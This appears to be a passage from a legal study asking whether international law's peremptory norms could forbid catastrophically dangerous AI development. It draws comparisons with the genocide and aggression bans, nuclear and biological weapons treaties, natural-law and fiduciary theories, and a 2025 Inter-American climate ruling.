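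Even states on opposite sides of a war condemn genocide. Lobo cites Russia's accusation of genocide against Ukraine, which Ukraine took to the ICJ. By contrast, a government that announces a budget for frontier AI is acting as though there were no ban. On the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, a government that did such work but apologised for it, or claimed some special justification, would help the rule. Open and proud support counts against the rule, which makes it hard to show that the ban is custom, and even harder to show that states as a whole accept it as peremptory.

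The obstacle would last only as long as governments kept defending the work. The ban on slavery became peremptory even though slavery was highly profitable and had powerful defenders, but only after the states that profited from it had abolished it. The MIRI draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so states could keep many of its benefits. They would still have to give up any benefits superintelligence might bring, which its supporters think would be far greater.

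The history of the ban on aggression shows that a norm can be peremptory even when its exact scope is unclear. In 1966 the ILC called the Charter's prohibition of force a conspicuous example of jus cogens, eight years before the General Assembly defined aggression. Since 2001 the ILC has usually referred instead to the prohibition of aggression, which is narrower. But every government knew that the ban covered an army crossing a border to seize territory.

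There is no agreed central case for AI. The MIRI draft forbids training runs that large developers already carry out. Suppose 150 states said they accepted a peremptory ban on dangerous AI, but fifty meant a limit on computation, fifty meant a ban on superintelligence, and fifty meant a ban on any system that could not be shut down. No single norm would have the support of all 150. They could probably all agree to forbid a system that its own developers expected to kill everyone. This central case would suit the risk rule best, but it would not settle whether most of the disputed projects are forbidden.

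### Did the recognised norms ever pass the test?

In the commentary to conclusion 23, the International Law Commission stresses that it "did not apply the methodology it set forth" when it compiled the list of eight norms in its annex. It kept the wording of its earlier work and did not try to define the norms' scope.

Some of the earlier work was not very rigorous either. In 1966 the International Law Commission (ILC) endorsed the ban on force, then mentioned other norms that members had suggested, including bans on genocide, piracy and the slave trade. In his fourth report (2019), Special Rapporteur Dire Tladi concluded that the ILC had most likely taken no position on those suggestions. Yet in 2001 the ILC wrote that there "seems to be widespread agreement" with examples it had listed in 1966, and it named genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. As support, it noted that widely ratified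 treaties prohibited these practices without exception.

The ILC has also left norms out of the annex after calling them peremptory. In 1976 it gave this status to obligations essential to protecting the human environment, such as a ban on massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas. In its 2022 commentary, the ILC mentions this norm and says that its absence from the annex does not rule out peremptory status.

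A supporter of the AI ban could reasonably complain of a double standard. The ILC listed the bans on genocide and aggression in its annex because it had called them peremptory before, but supporters of the AI ban have to show that a very large and representative majority of states accepts it as peremptory. Tladi (2024), in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms*, concedes that the ILC did not check whether such a majority had accepted each norm in the annex. He describes the annex as an empirical statement about the ILC's past work and "not necessarily a normative claim".

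But the norms could still pass the test that the ILC failed to apply. The ban on genocide is supported by a unanimous resolution and a treaty with more than 150 parties, and no government claims the right to break it. The ban on aggression is in the UN Charter, and for decades governments insisted that their own wars were defensive. This evidence existed before the ILC wrote its criteria, and anyone can assess it now.

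In his 2019 report, Tladi set out to assess the norms briefly against state practice and the decisions of international courts. He assumed that they already met the first criterion, since there could be "very little doubt" about this, and did not claim to be comprehensive. A former ILC member had joked that a list would take "five minutes or fifty years" to draw up. The ILC's approach was closer to the five-minute version, which was probably enough to establish that the ban on genocide is peremptory.

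Self-determination is a harder case. According to Tladi, its inclusion in the ILC's list of peremptory norms was the main reason the General Assembly could not agree on a resolution in 2022. Six states blocked a compromise text. South Africa and Sierra Leone supported the resolution and objected only for tactical reasons, after others had done so. The other four, China, Morocco, Cameroon and Russia, all faced accusations of violating norms on the list. All but Russia objected because of the annex containing the list. Tladi argues that four objections are far too few to remove a norm that states had already accepted, and says that nobody questioned the list when the ILC published it in 2001.

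If he is wrong and self-determination would fail a proper test, that would be a reason to reconsider self-determination, not evidence that states had accepted an AI ban. Governments have also mostly agreed to the test. Tladi reports that only Armenia opposed the basic method, arguing that peremptory norms rest on moral law rather than state practice. If an AI ban became peremptory by an easier route, the states most reluctant to obey it would have an argument for ignoring it.

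The annex suggests that a norm can become peremptory largely through repetition. The ILC names a norm, courts and scholars quote the ILC, governments raise no objection, and the ILC can then describe the norm as generally agreed. Supporters of an AI ban could try to start the same process, but it depends on governments not objecting. Endorsement by the ILC is also not enough. Fifty years after the ILC endorsed the pollution norm, it appears in the commentary as an example of what the list omits. An AI ban would meet stronger objections, because governments are competing to develop the technology.

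### Do existing peremptory norms already cover AI development?

A new peremptory norm would be unnecessary if one of the eight norms on the list already forbade catastrophically dangerous AI development. Existing law applies to AI, so a government that commits genocide with the help of AI is as guilty as one that uses rifles. Viveros Álvarez (2026), in *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, starts from the premise that all of international law applies to AI because the law is "technology neutral".

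Most work connecting AI with peremptory norms is about harmful uses of this sort. Rivera (2025) worries that autonomous weapons and state surveillance could help governments violate existing norms, and proposes a new category of "Digital Jus Cogens" to prohibit certain uses. Voss (2025) wants to build the bans on genocide, torture and racial discrimination into the governance of AI systems. Anand examines how AI complicates the law on incitement to genocide. *AI and Dolus Specialis*, a student article in the Fordham International Law Journal, discusses Israel's use of an AI system to generate bombing targets in Gaza and how genocide law should adapt to such weapons.

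In all these cases the danger comes from what people do with AI. The proposed prohibition would have to apply earlier, when a laboratory is training a system and may not intend to harm anyone.

The ban on genocide does not fit that situation because it requires specific intent. Under Article II of the Genocide Convention, the perpetrator must intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a system will kill everyone, and builds it anyway in the hope of curing cancer, is reckless but lacks this intent. Humanity is not one of the protected groups either. Extinction would destroy every group the convention protects, but nobody would have targeted the victims for belonging to one.

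The convention also obliges states to prevent genocide, which looks more promising. In 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the ICJ held that this duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. This wording is very close to that of the risk rule, but it also covers risks that a state should have known about, which the risk rule does not. However, the risk must be that someone will commit genocide with the intent the convention requires, so the duty does not cover the risk of an accident, however many people it might kill.

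The UN Secretariat's 1947 draft of the Genocide Convention would have punished research aimed at developing techniques of genocide, and the manufacture of materials by people who knew they were intended for genocide. Governments left these preparatory acts out of the final text. Even the 1947 draft would have covered research only if its purpose was genocide.

Crimes against humanity require an attack, though not an intent to destroy a group. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, murder or extermination is a crime against humanity only if it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population, and the perpetrator knows of the attack. The attack need not be military, but it must involve a course of conduct made up of acts such as killing or torture, and must follow a policy of a state or organisation. Training a model is not such an act,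 and if the model later escaped and killed people, the deaths would not result from a policy of attacking them.

A government that merely fails to regulate its AI companies is even further from committing this crime. Under the court's rules, a state can carry out a policy of attack by deliberately doing nothing, but only in exceptional circumstances and only if it consciously aims to encourage the attack. A judge may not infer the policy from inaction alone.

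The ban on aggression does not apply to a state that trains a model on its own territory, because the state is not using armed force against another state. The Kampala definition includes planning and preparation, but only of an act of aggression by a state. It would cover officials who developed an AI system for an invasion that then took place, but not a state that endangered its neighbours by accident.

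Self-determination comes closer to covering the danger of permanent disempowerment. Peoples have the right to decide their own political future, and an AI system that took lasting control of human affairs would end that right for all of them. A lawyer might therefore argue that a state violates self-determination by building such a system. The norm has mostly protected peoples from colonial rule and foreign occupation, and this argument would extend it to a loss of control that has not happened and that the state does not want. Governments that already dispute whether self-determination is peremptory are unlikely to accept the extension.

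Existing norms would still cover some of the worst projects. If two governments agreed to train a system to design a pathogen that would kill a particular ethnic group, the officials involved could be guilty of conspiracy to commit genocide before anyone released the pathogen. The agreement itself would also be void.

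## Why are nuclear weapons still not banned by a peremptory norm?

In January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly unanimously set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons. Eighty years later, nine states own more than 12,000 nuclear weapons. The danger of these weapons has not been enough to make a ban peremptory, mainly because the states that own them, and more than thirty allies under their protection, openly rely on them.

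### The 1996 opinion

The fullest judicial treatment of nuclear weapons is an advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice (1996). The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It did not ask about building them, which is the nuclear equivalent of AI development.

Some governments objected to the word "permitted" in the question put to the ICJ. They argued that states may do anything international law does not prohibit, and so need no permission to use a weapon. The ICJ found no rule that authorised the use of nuclear weapons, but also no rule that required authorisation. States had always made weapons illegal by prohibiting them rather than by failing to authorise them, so the court looked for a prohibition.

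The ICJ first looked for a ban in treaties. States had long forbidden poisoned weapons, and some governments argued that this covered nuclear weapons too. The ICJ disagreed, because states had understood those rules to mean weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. States had banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 by separate treaties, but had no such treaty for nuclear weapons. Other agreements kept nuclear weapons out of Antarctica and Latin America, restricted testing, or limited who could acquire them. The ICJ thought that these agreements might foreshadow a general ban but did not establish one.

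Custom looked like a more promising basis for a ban. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and opponents of the weapons took this restraint as a sign of *opinio juris*, meaning that states felt legally bound. The nuclear powers and their allies replied that the need had not arisen. They had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and they relied for their security on deterrence, the threat of a devastating response to an attack. The International Court of Justice found states "profoundly divided" on the matter and could not identify an *opinio juris*. Since 1961 large majorities in the General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against several of these resolutions or abstained. By eleven votes to three, the judges held that neither treaty nor custom contained a comprehensive ban.

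An AI ban could fail in the same way. The General Assembly could declare every year for 35 years that developing superintelligence is illegal, and a court might still find no customary rule against it if the states building superintelligence kept insisting that their security required it.

The judges then applied humanitarian law, which forbids armies from using weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or that cause unnecessary suffering. The ICJ found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements but was not certain that every use would violate them. Britain had given the examples of a small weapon fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in a sparsely populated area.

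Some governments also argued that these principles of humanitarian law were jus cogens. The International Court of Justice declined to decide this in paragraph 83, because the General Assembly had asked whether the law allowed the use of nuclear weapons, and the Court could answer that without ruling on the rank of the rules. It did call the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible", and the ILC later relied on that word when it described them as peremptory.

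Even if those rules of humanitarian law are peremptory, they do not imply a ban on nuclear weapons. A peremptory ban on indiscriminate attacks would forbid a state from destroying a city with a nuclear weapon, but it might not forbid using one to sink a warship. It also would not stop anyone from building the weapon in peacetime. Humanitarian law is even less help against dangerous AI development, which can happen without a war or a weapon.

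The opinion is also strong evidence that the scale of a danger does not create a ban. The judges agreed that nuclear weapons could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", but still looked for a rule that states had accepted.

### One state's survival and everyone's

The most disputed part of the opinion concerns self-defence. The International Court of Justice held that using nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict. But it could not say definitively whether a state might lawfully use them in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put its "very survival" at stake. The judges split seven to seven, because one of the fifteen had died, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, used his casting vote in favour of this answer.

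The seven judges who voted against the court's answer did so for opposite reasons. Christopher Weeramantry, Mohamed Shahabuddeen and Abdul Koroma thought that the law already forbade any use of nuclear weapons. Stephen Schwebel, the American vice-president, thought that some uses could be lawful and that a court should not say it had no view on the most important issue before it. Rosalyn Higgins of Britain pointed out that the answer left open the possibility that a use could violate humanitarian law and still be lawful, which not even the nuclear powers had claimed.

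Three of the judges addressed the conflict between one state's survival and everyone else's. Shahabuddeen argued that the freedom of states presupposes a world in which states coexist, so it cannot include a freedom to wipe out humanity. Weeramantry wrote that a state defending itself may not inflict catastrophe on neutral countries and future generations. Koroma objected that each state would judge for itself whether its survival was at stake, which would put self-defence above the law.

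Bedjaoui partly agreed with them, although his casting vote had decided the answer. In a separate declaration, he wrote that it would be reckless to place a state's survival above humanity's. He also had no doubt that the main principles of humanitarian law were jus cogens. These were his own views. The Court's opinion mentions every state's "fundamental right" to survival but does not settle whether that right outweighs humanity's interest in surviving.

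The omission matters for AI because governments can make a similar argument. Officials in one country might believe that a rival is a year away from superintelligence and would use it to dominate them. They might then conclude that their state can survive only if it builds superintelligence first, and accept a risk to everyone else.

The 1996 passage would give them little legal help. It concerns self-defence, which under the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and a rival's training run is not an armed attack. The ICJ also said only that it could not reach a firm conclusion on whether a threatened state may use nuclear weapons. Still, a government could cite the passage as a sign that international law does not readily require any state to accept its own destruction, and the ICJ did not say in the opinion that a state must do so for humanity's sake.

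Another part of the International Court of Justice's opinion would be more useful to supporters of an AI prohibition. The Court noted that none of the governments defending small, "clean" nuclear weapons had specified when their use would be justified, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. It therefore refused to endorse their view. Similarly, a government that claimed it needed superintelligence to survive could reasonably be asked to specify the circumstances exactly and to show that it could keep the system under control.

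### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those talks. Two decades later the nuclear powers had not done so, and other governments negotiated a treaty without any of the nine nuclear states. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and only the Netherlands voted against. The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

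On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join the treaty or accept any claim that it reflected or contributed to customary law. India and Pakistan issued similar statements. In 2018 all five permanent members of the Security Council, including China and Russia, issued a similar joint statement.

A government cannot prevent a custom from forming just by announcing that it won't. But these governments own nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so a court examining the practice of specially affected states would have to take their rejection seriously. Any of them could also cite these statements later to support a claim to be a persistent objector.

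The nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Four of the parties, including the Holy See and Palestine, are not UN members. The other 71 make up about 37% of the UN's membership, well short of a very large majority. Most of the parties are in Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia and the Pacific, and only Austria, Ireland and Malta are in the European Union.

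The parties to the TPNW have answered the argument about state survival. In March 2025 they declared that nuclear weapons threaten the security, and ultimately the existence, of every state, including those that own them, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025). On this view, a government that relies on the weapons to survive increases the threat to its own survival.

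Most states still look mainly to an older agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which has 191 parties. Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 a four-week conference to review the treaty became the third in a row to end without agreement. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) describes clashes between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme. The chair did not say who had blocked the final text, but *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran.

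According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), diplomats had already weakened the text by dropping a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. That treaty, the last one limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. UA.News reports that, for the first time since 1972, no binding limits on these arsenals remain.

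The failure gives the parties to the 2017 treaty a better political argument, since the older route to disarmament is plainly not working, but it does not give their treaty more legal force. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants at the conference affirmed that the 2017 treaty complements the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the parties regarded a ban on possession as peremptory, they would need to explain how it fits with the older treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament.

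Supporters of an AI ban may also try to sign a treaty before the countries that host the leading laboratories agree to join. Those countries could reject it in a short statement on the day other governments adopt it, as three of the nuclear powers did with the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### Would a nuclear attack be genocide?

Some lawyers have looked for an argument that does not require the nuclear powers' agreement. In *The Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Light of the Prohibition of Genocide*, Swazo and Islam (2024) argue that using nuclear weapons is genocide. The ban on genocide is already peremptory, so states would not have to accept a new norm.

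In 1998 the UN tribunal for Rwanda defined a national group as people who share a legal bond based on common citizenship. Swazo and Islam argue that the citizens of a country under nuclear attack would therefore be a group protected by the law on genocide. They also argue that, because everyone knows what a nuclear bomb does, a government that drops one must intend to destroy the people beneath it. The attacker need not aim to kill a whole nation, because the ICJ accepted in 2007 that genocide can take place within a limited area.

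Swazo and Islam extend this reasoning to threats and, more cautiously, to possession. The 1996 opinion held that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. Swazo and Islam concede that merely owning a nuclear weapon shows no genocidal intent, but they think the case becomes stronger when a government aims its missiles at an enemy's cities, as some versions of deterrence require.

The weak point is intent, because genocide requires an aim to destroy a protected group as such. In 1996 several governments put much the same argument to the International Court of Justice, asking it to infer intent from the well-known effects of nuclear weapons. The Court replied that a judge could find such intent only after considering the circumstances of each case. Swazo and Islam themselves accept that it would be hard to show that American leaders bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki to destroy the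 Japanese as a group. It is therefore hard to maintain that every nuclear attack would be genocide, since the only two in history may not qualify.

Extending the argument from use to threats raises a separate problem. The ICJ was interpreting the UN Charter, which forbids threats of force. But the Genocide Convention, which punishes attempt, incitement, conspiracy and complicity, does not list threats, so a threat to destroy a city may well be illegal without being genocide.

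The argument still works for some cases. A government that launched nuclear weapons at another country's cities to wipe out that country's people would commit genocide, and two governments could not lawfully agree to do it. This covers the worst uses of nuclear weapons but not their possession. It would cover even less of AI development, since a laboratory does not train AI systems to destroy a particular people.

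Swazo and Islam's second argument does not depend on genocidal intent. They think that because only nine states own nuclear weapons, the rest form a qualified majority that can bind those nine to a peremptory norm. They acknowledge in a footnote that allies of the nuclear powers complicate the count, but maintain that an overwhelming majority of states favour abolition.

A state's lack of nuclear weapons does not show that it believes international law prohibits them. About 150 of the 193 UN members are neither among the nine nuclear-armed states nor among their thirty-odd allies, but only 75 states have joined the 2017 treaty banning the weapons. Even joining does not by itself show that a state regards the ban as peremptory. Supporters of an AI ban would likewise be mistaken if they counted 190 countries as legally opposed to superintelligence because they have no programme to build it.

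Besides the count, Swazo and Islam draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who rejected consent as the basis of international law. He proposed instead a principle of salience, under which if many states with a large combined population have agreed on a code of practice, other states have at least a provisional duty to follow it, provided that doing so would make the international order more legitimate.

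The principle is attractive as an account of what governments ought to do, but it would replace the test in Article 53, which nearly all governments accept, with a judgement about legitimacy that they would disagree on. A provisional duty is also weaker than a peremptory one. Swazo and Islam admit that their appeal to natural law, the idea that moral principles limit what law can be, conflicts with current practice. They describe as "bold but arguable" the claim that a peremptory norm could override treaties that allow possession of nuclear weapons.

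They also suggest that the General Assembly could test their view by asking the ICJ for a new opinion on whether states may possess nuclear weapons at all. An ordinary lawsuit would be harder. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain, India and Pakistan for failing to negotiate on disarmament, but in 2016 the court dismissed all three cases because it found no legal dispute between the parties. The Assembly could request a similar opinion about AI, although the court might not give the answer that supporters of the request want.

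### Why states accepted a ban on biological weapons

States have come much closer to outlawing biological weapons than nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has more than 185 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The parties promise never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire such weapons. Because it bans development, the convention is the best existing model for an AI treaty.

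The convention forbids biological agents and toxins of "types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing specific germs. A laboratory may keep a vial of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could not justify keeping several tonnes. The definition can cover organisms that did not exist in 1972, and it still permits medicine and most of biology.

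The ban on development also does not cover research. In 1969 Britain proposed banning research aimed at producing the weapons, but the final text omitted that ban. The same experiment may help make a vaccine or a weapon, and an inspector watching it often could not tell which.

The ban on biological weapons is not in the International Law Commission's annex of peremptory norms, though the annex is not exhaustive. The case for peremptory status is strongest for the ban on their *use*. In a 2005 study for the Red Cross, Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck classed that ban as customary law in all armed conflicts. A lawyer could go further and derive it from the basic rules of humanitarian law, which are in the annex, because biological weapons spread disease to soldiers and civilians alike.

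That reasoning does not extend to making biological weapons in peacetime, where the evidence is mixed. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government claims a right to the weapons. But the convention lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and governments have rarely had reason to say whether two states could lawfully agree to build the weapons together. The ban on development is probably customary law by now. It is a good candidate for jus cogens, but that status has not yet been established.

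The Biological Weapons Convention succeeded partly because states thought they were giving up little. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers regarded these weapons as slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A superpower also had little reason to invest in a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Governments had no comparable substitute for nuclear weapons, and they have none for advanced AI.

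Even so, the Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In one sense the lie supported the rule, since a government that thought its programme lawful could have defended it. But the convention had no inspectors to expose the lie, and still has none. Compliance with an AI treaty might be easier to check while the largest training runs need enormous data centres.

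The convention's test of purpose is the greater difficulty for AI. Almost everyone who tries to build superintelligence will have a peaceful purpose, such as curing diseases, and may sincerely believe in it, so a rule that allowed any development with a peaceful justification would allow nearly all of it. The danger is that the system will escape control whatever its developers intended.

Smallpox is a better precedent. After doctors eradicated the disease, countries destroyed their samples of the virus or gave them up, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially kept any. A World Health Organization committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus, even when the aim is a vaccine. Governments accept this because an accident could harm every country, including the one whose laboratory caused it. But the arrangement rests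 on World Health Assembly recommendations, not jus cogens, and it concerns a virus that hardly any scientist needs, whereas governments would have to give up far more under a ban on AI research.

### Deterrence and AI that nobody can control

Nuclear weapons are useful to a government even if it never fires them. They stay in silos and submarines unless its officers decide to launch them, and they deter rivals from invading. This is why no nuclear power has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

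If superintelligence cannot be controlled, it offers its developer no such security. A government could not keep the system in reserve for an emergency, as it can with a missile, or use it to save the state. The question the ICJ left open in 1996, whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, would therefore have no equivalent for uncontrollable AI. Powerful states should find a ban on such AI easier to accept than a ban on nuclear weapons, because they would give up no security.

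But this holds only for governments that believe the premise. In 1946, physicists could tell any government exactly what an atomic bomb would do, whereas experts disagree about whether people could control superintelligence. A government that expects to control it will also expect larger benefits than nuclear weapons offered, such as help running an economy and designing new medicines. Better evidence that control is impossible, or at least very unlikely, would therefore do more for a ban than further warnings about how many people could die, since the nuclear powers have kept their weapons without ever disputing that they could kill hundreds of millions.

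Another difference is that no government yet has superintelligence, so none would have to dismantle it or rebuild its defences without it. States have found it fairly easy to ban nuclear weapons from places where nobody had yet put them, such as Antarctica in 1959, orbit in 1967 and the seabed in 1971. But companies and governments are already spending heavily on systems that might lead to superintelligence, and they will find it harder to stop as they come to depend on the results. The 1946 commission had a similar opportunity to act early, when only the United States had the bomb. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their weapons, the Soviets wanted the weapons destroyed first, and they still had not agreed when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

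## Can humanity's interest in survival take the place of acceptance by states?

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) looked for a ban that states had accepted. The opposite approach starts from the danger. If an activity could end humanity, the law must already forbid it, whether or not governments agree. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Everything the law protects presupposes living people.
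2. A legal order cannot permit conduct that would bring it to an end.
3. Some AI development carries a serious risk of doing that.
4. A peremptory norm therefore forbids such development, whatever states say.

If the argument worked, supporters of an AI ban would need neither a treaty nor customary practice, and the objections of the United States and China would not matter.

### Does a legal order have to forbid its own end?

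Every legal value presupposes living people in one sense, because nobody can enjoy a right without being alive. But a rule can presuppose something without requiring anyone to preserve it. Employment law presupposes employers, yet it lets companies close. The ban on torture presupposes people who can suffer, but nobody would be breaching it if there were no people left.

The argument needs a further value, and the obvious one is the right to life, since a system that killed eight billion people would deprive each of them of life. This is the ordinary objection to killing, applied to everyone. In law, though, it leads back to the duty to protect life, which has not yet produced a ban on any kind of AI development.

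Survival is also only part of the AI prohibition's purpose. If an AI system took permanent control of human affairs but kept everyone alive and comfortable, there would still be people for the law to protect, so the case for forbidding that outcome has to rest on self-government instead.

A legal order can permit its own end without contradiction. The Assembly of the League of Nations voted in April 1946 to dissolve the League, and Czechoslovakia's federal parliament voted in November 1992 to dissolve the country. Other legal orders took over in both cases, and none would after extinction. That makes extinction far worse, but it does not make it legally impossible to permit. A legal order can also fail to forbid something because its members could not agree, as happened with nuclear weapons.

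The claim is more plausible as a moral one. A legal system that protects ambassadors from arrest but gives no weight to human survival is hard to respect. But the claim is then about the law states ought to make, and the argument depends on a claim about the law they already have.

Humanity's interest in survival helps with one part of the test for jus cogens, the requirement that states accept a rule as one they cannot derogate from. Suppose states had already accepted a ban on AI development that risks extinction, but only as ordinary law, and two of them wanted to set it aside between themselves. Each could perhaps waive its own protection, but neither could waive the protection of the other 191 UN members, whose people would die too. A government that accepted the ban as law would therefore have little reason to think that states could derogate from it. The interest in survival might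 lead states that accept the ban as law to soon accept it as peremptory, but it does not show that the ban is law in the first place.

### Natural law and the state as trustee

The Austrian lawyer Alfred Verdross gave an early account of peremptory norms in a 1937 article, *Forbidden Treaties in International Law*. Verdross belonged to the natural law tradition and thought that every legal order rests on the ethics of a community. He argued that a legal order cannot recognise agreements that plainly contradict those ethics, much as national courts refuse to enforce immoral contracts. In his view, states have moral tasks, such as keeping order and caring for their people, and a treaty that prevented a state from performing them, for example by making it close its hospitals, would be void.

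On this view, a treaty between two governments to build a system that would probably kill their own citizens would be void too. But a government that builds dangerous AI by itself has made no treaty that could be void. Verdross also relied on tasks that civilised nations generally recognised, so his test still included recognition.

Verdross later served on the International Law Commission (ILC) while it drafted what became Article 53 of the Vienna Convention. In 1966 he wrote that peremptory rules serve the higher interest of the whole international community rather than the needs of individual states. A ban that protected everyone from extinction would fit this description very well, but so would rules that prevent ships from colliding on the high seas, which hardly anyone considers peremptory.

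Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent developed a more recent theory in *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens* (2009). A fiduciary is someone, such as a guardian or trustee, who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Most people never agreed to the power that states exercise over them. Drawing on Kant, Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that this power is legitimate only if the state holds it on the people's behalf and neither treats them as mere instruments nor subjects them to its arbitrary will.

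Some acts, such as enslaving people, are incompatible with that relationship. Criddle and Fox-Decent regard the norms against such acts as peremptory because a state must respect those norms to have any sovereign authority. It cannot use that authority to exempt itself from the norms, just as a guardian cannot sign away his duties to a child. State consent therefore has no role in making these norms binding.

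The fiduciary theory suits the AI case better than Verdross's does, because it applies to what a government does alone as well as to its treaties. A president who gambled with everyone's life for national prestige would be a bad trustee. But trustees may take risks for the people they serve, and sometimes have to. A government might honestly believe that superintelligence would cure most diseases, and that a hostile rival would otherwise build it first. Applying the theory would then mean judging whether the gamble was reasonable. The theory therefore supports something like the risk rule much more than it supports the full ban.

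The theory also has to explain what a government owes to foreigners, who are not subject to its power in the usual way. In their 2016 book, *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, Criddle and Fox-Decent treat states as trustees for humanity as well as for their own people. On this view, foreigners' lives count in deciding whether a project is too dangerous, and would probably decide the matter, since the people of any one country are a minority of those at risk.

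Other writers have looked for similar shortcuts. Haque explains peremptory norms by their moral function, and Ramcharan has proposed "instant jus cogens". Instant jus cogens would still require states to agree, as Cheng's instant custom does.

The ILC's answer to all such theories, which may seem cold to people worried about extinction, is that fundamental values cannot replace the two criteria. The theories mostly explain why a legal system should have peremptory norms, while the ILC was asking which norms states have given that rank.

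If the theories were used as tests, the result would also depend on who applied them. Criddle and Fox-Decent might conclude that an AI project betrayed the public's trust, while the government's lawyers might conclude that cancelling the project would. Counting the states that accept a prohibition is crude, but both sides could at least agree on the count.

### The climate opinion of 2025

The closest judicial support for the survival argument comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025). Chile and Colombia had asked the court what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. By four votes to three, the court held that a norm of jus cogens prohibits human conduct that may irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends.

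The majority's reasoning is close to the argument about survival:

- According to the best available science, irreversible damage to the common ecosystem is producing consequences "of existential proportions".
- Nobody can enjoy fundamental rights on a planet that cannot support healthy life, and peremptory norms already protect some of those rights.
- If international law did not categorically prohibit the damage, it would undermine the conditions those rights depend on.
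- States therefore have a peremptory duty to preserve the balance.

The Inter-American Court based the last step on the principle of effectiveness, under which judges interpret rights and duties so that they achieve their purpose. Lawyers use this principle routinely. If a treaty gives prisoners a right to appeal, for instance, a court may hold that the state must tell them the verdict, since the right would otherwise be useless. The majority went further and used the principle to derive a separate rule that binds every state.

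In *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Markus Gehring defends the ruling and sets out what the majority considered in addition to effectiveness. The majority reasoned that fundamental rights depend on a functioning ecosystem, and that the prohibition is necessary because nothing else would guarantee those rights. It also reasoned that the prohibition has a basis in general principles and in a growing international consensus, and that it does not contradict any existing rule.

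Gehring concedes that the court did not follow the ILC's method. He suggests that the court relied heavily on effectiveness partly because it was uneasy about the lack of global recognition. The court departed from the method knowingly, since lawyers had raised the question at the hearings. Gunjan Sharma, who represented Barbados, commented under Gehring's article that he had urged the judges to recognise the norm because it was universally recognised and important to other rights. He said this argument deviated from the ILC's standard.

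The same court had been more cautious eighteen months earlier. In November 2023 it held Peru responsible for failing to properly supervise the metal smelting industry that had polluted the air, water and soil of La Oroya, a town in the Peruvian Andes, for decades. It added that protecting the environment required the "progressive recognition" of a peremptory ban on serious and irreversible damage, which the international community would come to accept. The court was describing a process that states still had to complete, whereas the majority in 2025 treated it as complete.

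States had done little between November 2023 and 2025 to explain the change. Cerqueira's *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* quotes one of the dissenting judges, Patricia Pérez Goldberg, who found it hard to understand how a norm that lacked sufficient consensus in November 2023 could have gained it so soon. The composition of the majority explains more, because three judges had already written in La Oroya that the international community recognised the ban as jus cogens, and they needed only one more vote in 2025.

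The court's president also dissented. Hernández López (2025), in *Voto de la jueza Nancy Hernández López*, shared the majority's concern about irreversible damage but found no clear and settled agreement among states that the duty to prevent it allows no derogation. Even nearly universal treaties such as the Paris Agreement leave governments wide discretion and rely on voluntary commitments. She also pointed out that no international court had recognized the older duty not to harm other countries' territory as jus cogens.

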